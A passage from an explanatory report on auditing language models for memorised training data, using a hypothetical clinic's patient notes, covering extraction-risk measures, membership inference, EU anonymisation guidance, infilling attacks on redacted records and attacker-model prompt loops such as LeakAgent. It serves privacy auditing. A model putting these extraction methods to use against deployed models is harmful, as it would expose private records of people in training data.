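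Because a single book is not a random sample, the team dropped the p-value for books and kept the comparison. They matched each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a control, a later book by the same author. They then scored every overlapping 50-token passage and set the threshold at the control's highest score. They had to clean the controls first, because *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had probably seen in training. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the passages above the threshold covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, just over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Only one passage in the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, scored above the threshold.

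These thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the passage, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore call a record "extractably memorized" only if it beats its controls and the model would almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of queries. With a limit of 100,000 queries, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that qualifies falls from 68.5% to 12.3%. An auditor should report both shares, because further training can make more of the memorized text extractable.

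### The chance of extraction over many attempts

An auditor who has the weights can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce a record, rather than sampling until a rare output appears. In probabilistic extraction, the auditor runs the model once on the opening of a record followed by its true continuation, then multiplies together the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the continuation. The product, *q*, is the chance that one attempt produces the continuation exactly.

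Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, test Llama 1 13B on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. When the model always outputs its most probable next token, it ends the passage with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so the passage fails the usual exact-match test. But the exact text has a probability of 0.143, so ordinary sampling would produce it about once in seven attempts.

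The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If Varga's summary has a *q* of 0.001, 2,000 samples give about an 86% chance of extracting it, and about 3,000 give 95%. If 3,000 attempts never produce the summary, the auditor can be 95% confident that *q* is below 0.001 for that prompt and those settings. After only 100 failed attempts, *q* could still be as high as 0.03.

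The settings matter because many services sample from only the *k* most probable tokens. If any token of a record falls outside that group, the model can never output the record exactly, so the choice of *k* affects which records can be extracted. Liu and colleagues found that with *k* set to 40, extraction from Llama 3.1 8B levelled off at about 1.5% of the sequences they tested, even with 100,000 attempts.

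To avoid depending on one setting, they calculate a worst case from the rank of each true token. If the right token is the third most probable, an attacker could set *k* to 3 and flatten the probabilities until all three tokens were equally likely, giving a one-in-three chance of producing the right one. For a three-token diagnosis whose tokens rank first, third and second, the chance is at most 1 × 1/3 × 1/2, or one in six. This overstates the practical risk because a real attacker doesn't know the ranks and usually can't change the settings at every token. The upper bound is still useful when the clinic doesn't know what settings its clients will choose.

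### Counting outputs that are almost exact

Even *q* leaves out continuations that differ from the record by only a comma. Near-verbatim extraction risk is the total probability of all continuations within a chosen number of edits of the record. In the *Gatsby* example, the exact text, the version with the ellipsis and one other close version have a total probability of 0.358, two and a half times that of the exact text alone.

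Adding up the probabilities of all the close versions is impossible in practice. For a 50-token passage and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion continuations differ from the original in at most two places. Sampling is slow, because reliably estimating a risk of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples per passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation. The program keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations, extends each by its likeliest next tokens, keeps the 20 most probable results, and repeats this to the end of the passage. It then adds the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The sum can't exceed the true risk, because the program leaves continuations out and never counts one twice.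 The method takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

With OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, including near-verbatim matches raised the share of extractable sequences from 1.42% to 2.57%, counting a sequence as extractable if its probability was at least 0.001. Some sequences had a verbatim probability of zero but a near-verbatim probability above 0.85, so an exact-match audit would have classified them as safe.

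The auditor should allow a few tokens of difference in prose but require names, dates and numbers to match exactly. If the model changes one digit of Varga's insurance number, the result may be another patient's number or nobody's. Embedding similarity is looser than a tolerance of a few tokens because it also accepts complete rewording.

### Exposure

Exposure, the canary measure from *The Secret Sharer*, has this formula:

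$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of possible secrets}) - \log_2(\text{rank of the true one})$$

To find the rank, the tester orders every code of the same format by the probability the trained model gives it. If the true code comes fifth out of 10,000, its exposure is 13.29 − 2.32 = 10.97. Exposure rises by one point each time the rank halves.

This is almost the same measurement as the conformal test, with the unused codes as controls. Fifth place among 10,000 gives *p* = 0.0005, and the exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of *p*. The equivalence holds only if the tester picked the code at random. A real diagnosis is not random, and Varga's would rank near the top even in a model that was never trained on her note.

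A code can have maximum exposure and still be impractical to recover. It can rank first out of 10,000 with a probability of only 0.0002 if the model spreads the remaining probability almost evenly over the other codes. An attacker would then need about 15,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it, more than the 10,000 guesses needed to try every code.

### Membership-inference scores

A membership-inference test gives each record a score that should be higher for training records. The usual summary is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random non-training record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means that every training record scores higher than every non-training record.

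Many tests on fine-tuned models average the difference in loss between the base model and the fine-tuned one. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) examined this difference token by token in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on 10,000 synthetic lessons in the style of the educational website Khan Academy. The average loss per token fell by 0.393 on the training lessons and by 0.331 on lessons it had not seen. The largest falls were useless for telling the two groups apart because they came from terms that appear throughout the subject, as "mellitus" would for the clinic.

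Chen and colleagues' attack slides a short window along the text and checks at each position whether the fine-tuned model has a lower loss than the base model. The score is the share of positions where it does, averaged over several window sizes, so one extreme token can't dominate it. Across eleven datasets, the average AUC was 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the strongest earlier attack. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of the training records, compared with 5.2% for the earlier attack. The attacker must already have the text and needs the loss on every token, which they can compute from the weights or get from some serving software.

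Even an AUC above 0.8 provides little certainty about any one person. On the Khan Academy lessons, the AUC was 0.837, and the attack found 14.6% of training records at a false-positive rate of 1% and 2.6% at a rate of 0.1%. If an insurer ran it with the same success on 100,000 people, 5,000 of whom had a note in the clinic's training data, it would correctly flag 730 patients and wrongly flag 950 other people at the 1% rate, so most of the flags would be wrong. At the 0.1% rate, it would flag 130 patients correctly and 95 people wrongly.

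A correct flag also recovers no text, since the attacker had to supply the record. But it can still do harm if, for example, the clinic had trained only on HIV patients' notes, because knowing that a patient's record was in the training data would then reveal their diagnosis.

These scores also don't reliably find the records that are easiest to extract. Liu and colleagues explain that membership inference depends on how much training raised a record's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability ended up. For example, training might raise the probability of a standard sentence such as "Return if symptoms get worse" from 0.80 to 0.90. The sentence is easy to extract, but the small increase reveals little about membership. Training might also raise the probability of an insurance number from one in a billion to one in 100,000. This ten-thousandfold increase is a strong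 sign of membership, but an attacker would need about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the number.

Liu and colleagues prove that a limit on one risk, extraction or membership inference, does not in general limit the other. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails, the emails that were easiest to extract only partly overlapped with those that membership inference identified best. Scores based on the model's own loss tracked extraction risk fairly closely. Scores that adjusted for a reference model's loss, including the best of their membership tests, tracked it less well. An audit that relies on membership inference alone can therefore miss the records at greatest risk of extraction.

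Liu and colleagues count predictable text as extractable even if the model would have produced it without training on it. This definition is reasonable for copyright, where reproducing a famous book is a problem regardless of where the model learned it. For patient privacy, the same definition puts harmless boilerplate near the top of the list of extractable text, and the auditor needs matched controls to remove it.

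### When the law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the clinic would have fewer duties if its model counted as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, set out a test for this in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (December 2024). For every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model must be insignificant. So must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the clinic or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

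The clinic has to show that extraction is unlikely, whereas in the conformal test the burden is on the auditor to show memorisation. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried. A good average result isn't enough either, because a model that protects 4,999 patients but readily reveals Varga's diagnosis is not anonymous. Regulators may accept different levels of testing for a model that only employees can use and one that is open to the public, so the plan to admit outside agents is important to the clinic's case.

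In July 2026, the EDPB adopted broader draft guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that the consultation ran until 30 October. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that the guidelines should replace a 2014 opinion once they are final. They matter for models because the 2024 opinion directs regulators to the EDPB's most recent guidance on anonymisation.

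The draft treats data as anonymous if it meets three criteria. The data must not contain a unique combination of details about one person, must not allow anyone to link it with other data about that person, and must not support a specific and meaningful inference about them. Data that fails any of these needs further analysis. The EDPB suggests checking whether an inference depends on someone's records by comparing versions of the released data produced with and without those records. This is the same idea as counterfactual memorisation. If only the model trained on Varga's note links her name with diabetes, the inference depends on her data. If both models predict diabetes from her age and her metformin, the inference comes from knowledge of the general population.

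The draft also allows the same data to be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The clinic's model could in principle be anonymous for an agent that only reads text but not for a partner hospital that has the weights. The clinic can't make the model anonymous for a holder by contract alone, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban on identifying patients as equivalent to a legal prohibition.

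### Figures for an audit report

Under the 2024 opinion, regulators should look for records of who tested the model, when, how, how thoroughly and with what results. For Varga's summary, the main entry might be *p* = 0.005 against 999 controls, and *q* = 0.001 when the prompt contains the first half of the summary. A reader can interpret those two numbers only if the report also contains the following.

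| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and access | The exact version, the prompts and sampling settings, and whether the tester had text only, token probabilities or the weights |
| Controls | Their number and source, how the auditor kept them out of training, and any that later proved to overlap with it |
| Memorisation | The rates for training records and controls side by side, the false-positive limit, and the number of records tested |
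| Matching rule | The length of the passage, the number of edits allowed, and which details had to match exactly |
| Chance of extraction | The highest *q* for any patient as well as the average, and the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance |
| Failed attempts | How often the tester tried each record, and the largest *q* that those failures leave possible |
| People affected | The number of different patients whose details appeared, as well as the number of outputs |
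| Membership inference | The AUC, plus the share of training records found at false-positive rates of 1% and 0.1% |
| Source of each leak | The base model's result on the same prompt, and the result with an empty context and the memory store switched off; with several agents, also the channel through which the detail leaked |

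## Testing a model by querying it

Most of the figures in such a report come from queries to the finished model. The auditor chooses the records, sets the level of access, generates outputs, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and verifies the best candidates. A mistake at any step can distort the result without being obvious, so each step needs its own check.

### The two basic tests

In a prefix test, the tester gives the model the start of a training record and checks whether it continues the record correctly. Szep and colleagues did this with the Munich hospital letters, and the clinic's auditor could do it with the summary of Ines Varga's note. If the auditor draws records at random, the success rate estimates the share of the dataset that someone who has the records' openings could recover. Most outsiders don't have the openings, but the risk could still be higher than this rate, because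 Szep and colleagues found it to be roughly a lower bound on what more elaborate prompts extract.

In a free-sampling test, the tester gives the model little or no text, collects thousands of outputs and ranks them by how likely they are to be training data. Carlini and colleagues attacked GPT-2 this way. The test is closer to what a stranger could do and can turn up records nobody thought to check. But a record that never appears in 10,000 samples may still come out when someone supplies its first line, so the clinic should run both tests.

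### Choosing records and fixing the access

The auditor needs real records, canaries and matched controls. A random sample of real records supports a claim about the whole dataset. The auditor should add unusual notes, such as those that mention rare diseases, and report their results separately. The sample should also include every language in the data. On a synthetic multilingual dataset, Szep and colleagues extracted names more often in English and Spanish than in German, Italian or Swedish. Canaries have to go into the data before training, so an auditor who arrives afterwards cannot use them.

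Poor controls can make a model appear to leak training data when it doesn't. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, trained a classifier to separate training documents from other documents by their words alone, without querying a language model. On the WikiMIA benchmark, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.97, because the training documents describe earlier events than the others. On a benchmark that takes both groups from the same collection, it reached 0.65. The clinic's auditor can run the same check. If word counts alone separate the notes from the controls, a difference in the model's scores may reflect wording rather than memorisation.

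The access level includes what the tester already knows as well as what the interface returns. When Szep and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B only the text before each name, it produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one afterward. When they added the name's first letter, it produced 25 before and 91 afterward. An auditor who left out the letter would have concluded that fine-tuning had no effect.

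A tester can also underestimate what text-only access allows. For example, it doesn't completely rule out scores based on probability. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) describes a way to estimate each word's probability under black-box access and build a membership score from the estimates.

### Generating outputs and removing duplicates

A test that uses short prefixes or few samples can miss memorisation. In tests by Szep and colleagues, the success rate rose sharply as the prefix grew from 25 to 50 tokens, but usually rose little after that. Maricato found that 16 tokens were enough for pretraining data, although shorter prefixes needed more samples. The auditor should plot the success rate against prefix length and against the number of samples. If it is still rising at the largest values tried, the test stopped too early.

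In free sampling, a model trained to answer questions may also produce an empty or generic reply because it gets no question. Raising the temperature setting flattens the probabilities before sampling, which adds variety but also produces more nonsense. Many near-identical outputs suggest that the temperature is too low, and many malformed ones suggest that it is too high.

The auditor must remove duplicates before ranking the outputs, or copies of one memorised record could fill the top of the list. Outputs that differ only by a comma should count as duplicates. The auditor should still record the number of copies, because agreement between independent samples can be a sign of memorisation, and checking for it doesn't require the model's probabilities.

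*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this sign to test Evo 2, a model that writes DNA sequences. The team sampled up to 30 continuations of each opening and looked for groups that nearly agreed. Of 888 such groups, 85 matched a stretch of pretraining data at least 500 DNA letters long. But related organisms share long stretches of DNA, so a match may be weak evidence of memorization. Only 22 outputs matched a single training record and passed the filters for repetitive sequences. When the team also discarded outputs with a close relative in the collection that had supplied the prompts, between 4 and 11 remained, depending on how close a relative they allowed. Agreement is an easy way to find candidates, but a model's outputs also agree whenever the continuation is obvious.

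### Ranking and verifying

With token probabilities, the simplest score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Perplexity is low when the model predicts the text well, but models also predict generic and repetitive text well. Mao and colleagues found that the DNA sequences with the lowest perplexity were mostly repetitive. At the clinic, the same problem would put "Return if symptoms get worse" at the top of a list of the lowest-perplexity text.

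One remedy adjusts the perplexity for how much a compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks a lot. Another compares the fine-tuned model with the base model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this comparison only at tokens where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong. Its method runs each model once per text, whereas two earlier attacks needed about 42 and 101 runs. As with "mellitus", though, using the base model as the reference moves text in the clinic's house style up the list.

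Verification goes wrong when the tester accepts a match with any record in the dataset. Without the name's first letter as a hint, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B gave the correct name for one hospital letter, but 1,604 of its outputs matched a name somewhere in the hospital data. The base model, which had never seen the hospital letters, produced 1,940 such matches. Most of these matches are probably common German names.

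Maricato tested Pythia-6.9B on 500 documents from its pretraining data, each containing a real email address or telephone number, and added a control for each document. The model generated 32 continuations of the text just before the address or number, then 32 continuations of an unrelated text. A document counted as leaked only if the exact address or number appeared in the first set and not in the second. For email addresses, the control reduced the measured leak rate from 26.7% to 21.3%. In total, 83 of the 500 documents leaked, and the rate was about three times as high in computer code as in prose.

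Prompting the model with the opening of another patient's note rules out strings that the model produces after any prompt. It does not rule out a good guess, because changing the opening also removes the clues that the guess depends on. If the opening of Varga's note mentions metformin, the model may answer "diabetes" after that opening but not after another patient's, without having memorised either note. The auditor still needs the base model's answer and the statistical comparison with held-out notes.

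### A study of task bots

*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* covers each step from sampling to ranking. A task bot turns a conversation into a structured record of what the user wants, called a dialogue state. Each entry has a domain, a field and a value, such as restaurant, food and Italian. The bot uses the state to search a database, then writes its reply. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B with LoRA on MultiWOZ, a public collection of 8,438 conversations about services such as restaurants, hotels and trains.

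The attacker in this study can send any text and see the probabilities of the next tokens, but has neither the weights nor the original conversations. The attacker must also be able to start the bot at the point where it writes the dialogue state, which a service that accepts only ordinary user messages would usually prevent. The team points out that fragments of dialogue states can leak through debugging logs, monitoring interfaces and links between applications.

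The attack looks only for dialogue states. The team assumes that the bot can't have memorised the users' messages, because training never required it to produce them. That assumption is doubtful, because Szep and colleagues extracted names from model inputs.

The team first tried free sampling with methods from earlier research. Choosing the most probable token each time gave an empty state, because the bot had no conversation to work from. Ordinary random sampling did better. Its 10,000 samples included 336 distinct states that appeared in the training data, about 14% of all the distinct states generated. Most were short and unremarkable, and one restaurant's name came up hundreds of times.

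The team then ranked the distinct outputs and kept the top 100. When they ranked by perplexity, at most 26% of these states were correct, as were about 67% of the individual values in them. The study's introduction and conclusion give these figures as the best results without a prefix, but ranking by a corrected score raised them to 42% and 76%.

The corrected score allows for values that are common everywhere. It is

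$$\text{score} = \frac{\log P(\text{continuation} \mid \text{opening})}{\log P(\text{continuation})}$$

where a low score means that the opening makes the continuation much easier to predict. Suppose the clinic's booking agent gives "diabetes clinic, Thursday" a probability of 0.1 after Varga's name and 0.0001 on its own. The score is −2.30 / −9.21, or 0.25. If "general practice, Monday" has a probability of 0.1 after her name and 0.05 on its own, the score is 0.77. Perplexity after the name would rank the two equally if they had the same number of tokens, but the corrected score puts the diabetes appointment first. With no prefix, the opening is just the label that introduces a dialogue state.

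A bot that copies its opening into the continuation can also get a low score. The team saw this, for example, when the bot gave a restaurant's name as the name of a tourist attraction. A moderate penalty on repeated tokens improved the results.

In the prefix test, the team gave the bot the first entries of a real dialogue state and asked for the rest. They also limited it to valid domains and fields but let it choose the values. To find the valid fields, they had ChatGPT pose as a customer and collected the fields the bot used in its answers. In the best case, this found every domain and field, along with some wrong ones. The restriction prevented malformed outputs, and the attack recovered thousands of training states. When the team ranked the results by the corrected score, more than 70% of the top 100 states and all of the values were correct in the best case.

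In this test, ranking whole states by ordinary perplexity worked worse than ordering them at random. Perplexity scored each prefix together with its continuation, and the bot gave the prefixes high probability because they came from the training data, even when the continuation was wrong. An auditor can easily detect this problem by comparing a ranking with a random selection of the same size.

Longer prefixes lowered the share of correct states until the prefixes had more than about six entries. Earlier work on pretraining data had found the opposite. MultiWOZ has a separate training example for each turn of a conversation, so an entry from the first turn appears again in every later one. Short states therefore repeat many times, and long ones are rare. A prefix can also have many reasonable continuations. Two people who want an expensive Chinese restaurant may want different parts of town,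 so the bot can learn which field comes next without learning which value goes in it. As the prefixes grew, the correct field ranked first between 40% and 70% of the time, while the correct value ranked first between 20% and 30% of the time.

### Why high precision can mean little recovery

Precision is the share of selected outputs that are correct, and coverage is the share of the training data that the attack recovers. The two differed widely in the task-bot results. One search method produced only five distinct states, all correct, for a precision of 100%. Those states contained 4 of the 4,510 distinct values in the dataset, or less than 0.1%. Another method found 315 correct values, or 7% of the total, but only about 11% of the values it produced were correct.

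Ranking widens the gap between precision and coverage because it discards outputs. If 42 of the top 100 states are correct, the attacker has recovered only 42 states from more than 8,000 conversations. An attacker who wants to blackmail a few patients might care most about precision, while the clinic also needs to know how many of its patients are exposed. The prefix test has the same problem if the auditor reports only the top-ranked outputs. To estimate coverage, the auditor has to count every record tested, including the failures.

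Both figures also depend on the study's definition of correct, which counts any state that matches a training state or part of one. One of the extracted states was a train on Friday for two people, which anyone could guess. The team did not run the same test on a model trained on other conversations, so the results don't show how many of the correct states the bot had memorised. This hardly matters for restaurant bookings, but a clinic would have to repeat the test with matched controls before telling anyone that their appointments had leaked.

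### Models that fill a gap from both sides

Most language models write from left to right, so testers supply the start of a record. Diffusion language models instead start with a text in which some or all tokens are masked, and fill in the masks over several steps, in almost any order. They can use the text on both sides of a gap.

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (Wang and Asokan, 2026) tested two fine-tuned diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, on 100-token passages with half of the tokens visible. The fully fine-tuned LLaDA completed 0.18% of passages exactly when the first 50 tokens were visible, and 0.41% when 25 tokens were visible at each end. The same change raised the share of email addresses recovered from the Enron dataset from about 2% to 6%.

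The risk is much greater when only the private detail is missing. If the clinic publishes its notes with the names and telephone numbers blacked out, someone who also has the model can ask it to fill in the blanks. In the equivalent test on Enron emails, LLaDA recovered 40.5% of the email addresses exactly, compared with 1.4% before fine-tuning. For telephone numbers, the figures were 28.9% and 0.3%. The base model's low scores show that few of these details were easy to guess.

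Wang and Asokan also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, on the same emails. It recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the text before them, while LLaDA recovered 16.3%. They then had Llama 2 write 16 candidates for each gap, appended the text after the gap to each one, and kept the candidate with the lowest perplexity. This raised its result by 14 percentage points to about 50%, higher than LLaDA's best. A prefix test can therefore underestimate the risk for ordinary models too. An organisation that has released redacted records should test with the text on both sides of each redaction.

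A diffusion model can also work backwards from a response to its prompt. Given only the response, LLaDA reconstructed 3.4% of short training prompts exactly, and Dream reconstructed 1.8%. Both models were trained on the prompts as well as the responses, so the rates might be lower for a model trained only on responses. If the clinic had built its system on a diffusion model, an agent that received a summary could try to recover the original note.

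Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, prove that using more steps, with fewer tokens filled in at each, increases the chance of exact recovery, provided the filling order stays the same and more correct context never makes the correct tokens less likely. For example, suppose the model gives "Ines" a probability of 0.5 and "Varga" 0.1 when both are masked. If it fills them in together, the chance of getting both right is 0.05. If it fills in "Ines" first and then gives "Varga" a probability of 0.6, the chance is 0.30.

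In experiments on Enron emails, the number of tokens filled in at once had a large effect on extraction. A fine-tuned LLaDA completed email addresses from 3,000 prefixes, and an address counted as extractable if 10,000 attempts had at least a 50% chance of producing it. Filling in all the tokens at once gave 9 extractable addresses, while filling in one at a time gave 179, so an audit at the faster setting would have missed most of them.

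Luo and colleagues also trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data. By the same measure, 16 addresses were extractable from the diffusion model and 213 from the left-to-right model. Diffusion models may well be safer against someone who has only the start of a record, but they may still be unsafe against someone with a redacted copy. The audit report for a diffusion model should state which tokens were visible and how many steps the model took.

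The share of masked tokens a model recovers is weak evidence of memorisation, because single missing words are easy to guess from their neighbours. When Wang and Asokan masked half of the tokens at random, LLaDA recovered 56% of them but completed only 0.37% of the passages exactly.

### What access to the weights adds

A tester who has the weights can also compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, if the base model is public. These comparisons mostly reveal what kind of data the model was trained on, and they rarely reveal anything about a particular record.

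Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations, the numbers passed between layers, over the first five tokens. When they scaled up this difference and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training data. For example, a model trained on invented facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with text resembling a baking manual.

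They gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what 33 models had been trained to do. With five queries to each pair of models, it identified the general purpose of 91% of the 33. An agent with 50 queries but no activation results identified it for 39%. When graded on more detailed descriptions, the agent with activation results reached one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

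The traces come from whatever the training examples have in common. When the team mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agents could no longer identify the purpose reliably. Broad training on conversations left almost no trace. At the clinic, the method might reveal that the model had trained on medical summaries, which isn't secret. If every patient had the same stigmatised disease, the method might reveal that too, which would be more serious.

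*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) requires only the models' output scores for every possible next token. It compares the scores on unrelated text and counts which tokens fine-tuning raised most often. This method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, even when the fine-tuning data was mixed with twice as much ordinary text. It can also reveal the format of the data. For one model, a group of raised tokens consisted almost entirely of fragments of words in capitals from the training documents' headings. Commercial services that return at most the top twenty probabilities don't provide enough information for this method. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) instead trains an adapter that lets a fine-tuned model describe its own changes in words.

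*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to working back from the weights to a dataset. Its method, SELECT, searches a public collection for documents that would have had a similar effect on the model to the original training data. Methods that reconstruct training images gradually adjust a picture until it would produce the observed weights, but this doesn't work for text because text consists of separate tokens.

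SELECT subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's to find the direction in which training moved them. For each public document, it calculates the gradient, which determines how training on that document would change the weights. It then builds up a set of documents that together would move the weights in the same direction. The fine-tuned model supplies any labels the documents need. Choosing the documents that score best individually works badly, because they tend to be nearly identical.

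In one experiment, the target was a GPT-2 model that sorted news stories by topic. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and a new model trained on them reached 80% accuracy, compared with 66% for random passages and 88% for the real training data. For film reviews, accuracy was 64% with SELECT, 55% with random passages and 81% with the real data. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on web documents, SELECT brought the perplexity down to 2.3, compared with 3.3 for random documents and 2.0 for the real training documents.

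The chosen passages were useful substitutes for the real data, but they were not much closer to it than random passages were. On a measure of the distance in meaning between two datasets, the chosen passages scored 1.07 in the news experiment, random passages scored 1.11, and a sample of the real data scored 0.685. A rival could use SELECT to imitate the clinic's model, but could not produce Varga's note from a collection that didn't contain it.

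SELECT might help someone who has a large collection with some of the real training records hidden in it. When Morris and colleagues mixed real training records into the public collection, SELECT's results improved as the share of real records grew. This is weak evidence that SELECT can pick out the real records, because a random selection would also improve as their share grew.

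## Extraction carried out by another language model

An auditor can write extraction prompts by hand, or have another language model write them and improve them by trial and error. Automation makes it easy to try thousands of prompts, but it also makes the results harder to interpret, because the attacking model may supply some of the text that the target appears to have memorized.

### How the loop works

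An attacker model writes a batch of prompts, the target model answers them, and a program scores each answer. The attacker then writes variations on the best prompt, and the cycle repeats. Some versions also train the attacker to write more prompts like those that scored well.

An auditor who has the training data can score each answer by comparing it with the record. This makes the search efficient, but every score also gives the attacker information about the record. Suppose the clinic's model has memorised nothing and repeats any number in its prompt. The score is how many digits match Ines Varga's nine-digit insurance number. The attacker starts with nine zeros, changes one digit at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. In fewer than 100 attempts, the attacker will have the whole number and the clinic's model will output it. An outsider couldn't do this, because computing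 the score requires the number.

An auditor who uses another language model to refine extraction prompts in a loop should check whether the most successful prompts already contain the record's content. The auditor should also run the same loop on matched control records that the target was not trained on. If the loop "recovers" the controls equally well, the text is not coming from the target's weights.

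### Two attackers from 2024

Kassem, Mahmoud and colleagues (2024), in *Alpaca against Vicuna*, used a loop to extract pretraining text from chat models. They took passages of 200 to 500 tokens and treated the last two-thirds of each as the text to recover. GPT-4 read the whole passage and turned it into an instruction. A small open model, Zephyr 7B, wrote 24 paraphrases of the instruction, and the program kept the one with the highest score. They repeated this for three rounds. The score was

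$$\alpha \cdot \text{overlap}(\text{answer}, \text{hidden text}) - (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{overlap}(\text{prompt}, \text{hidden text})$$

where the overlap depends on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the score penalises a prompt that contains the hidden text.

The loop's prompts produced more overlap with the hidden text than the usual prefix test, which prompts the model with the passage's real opening. For computer code and the chat model Tulu, the overlap rose from 0.274 to 0.359. The loop's prompts shared slightly less wording with the hidden text than the real openings did, so they didn't simply quote it. But GPT-4 had read the passage, and a detailed instruction can lead a model to produce similar text even when the instruction shares little wording with that text.

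Kassem and colleagues checked for this with a set of books, only some of which were in the training data. On a scale of 100, the overlap was 23.3 for books in the training data and 16.7 for the others. About 70% of the overlap can therefore arise without memorisation. The difference is reasonable evidence that the target had memorised some of the books, but it doesn't identify which passages. The same problem affects their test of a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. The loop reached an overlap of 23.6 with the books, compared with 10.2 for ordinary openings, and some of that increase probably came from the prompts.

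The results were similar when the first instruction contained only the opening of each passage, which makes the loop more credible as an attack. An outsider would still need a replacement for the score. The team trained a classifier to predict which prompts would trigger memorised text, but it was only moderately accurate, and they describe their method as mainly an auditing tool.

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train the attacker in *LeakAgent*. Most of their experiments extracted system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), which are in the target's context rather than its weights. To extract training data, they attacked OLMo, an open model with a searchable training set. The attacker first searched widely for any training text that the target tended to output. It then concentrated on the most promising records and was rewarded according to how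 similar the target's answer was to the record. A small bonus for unusual prompts kept it from settling on a single prompt.

Over 20,000 queries, 5.9% of the answers (about 1,180) matched training data. The attacker's starting prompt succeeded 0.1% of the time and the wide search alone reached 0.2%, so almost all of the gain came after the attacker began to aim at chosen records. The matches could come from far fewer than 1,180 records, because the reward encourages the attacker to extract the same ones again. The reward formula also has no penalty for a prompt that contains the record, so the attacker could in principle have learned some of the text from its scores, as in the insurance number example. Only a run on unseen text could rule this out. Some training runs failed, and many of the prompts were random strings of tokens.

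A more recent design avoids comparing answers with a known record. *Retracing the Past* (2025) builds on the observation that models often emit memorised text when they become and stay very uncertain about the next token. It optimises prompts to produce this state. The score depends on the target's uncertainty, so it can't leak the record to the attacker. However, the version for chat models first fine-tunes the target on prompts with irrelevant answers, which most clients can't do. The tester also needs the training data, or a substitute, to verify the output.

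Extraction may not require optimised prompts. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) found that sampling with no prompt, or with a single common word, reproduced about as much training text as prompting with real openings of training texts. For OLMo 3, the longest copied stretch averaged 53 tokens without a prompt, twice as long as with an opening.

### Sampling from an empty chat template

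Barbero and colleagues applied this kind of sampling to fine-tuning data on a large scale. Their method requires control of the chat template but, unlike the backdoor attack by Zhang and colleagues, no preparation of the base model. They studied OLMo 2 because its developers had published the roughly 939,000 examples used for supervised fine-tuning. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version only the tokens that open a user's turn and sampled a million outputs.

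They embedded every output and every training example with a Google model. They paired each output with its most similar training example and counted the pair as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.95. They chose this threshold by hand after reading pairs at several levels of similarity.

String matching found very few matches in 100,000 outputs under the usual limit, which allows edits to about a tenth of the text. The team estimates that it undercounts what the model reproduces by at least a factor of ten. In one case, the model reproduced a multiple-choice algebra question and its solution but changed the incorrect answer choices. That output is as useful a training example as the original, but its string similarity was only 0.699, compared with an embedding similarity of 0.986.

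The template made the outputs modestly more similar to the fine-tuning data. The average similarity to the nearest training example was 0.857 with only the marker that begins a text, and 0.892 with the opening of the user's turn added. A client of a closed service would have to imitate the template's special tokens with ordinary text, which Barbero and colleagues consider possible but did not attempt.

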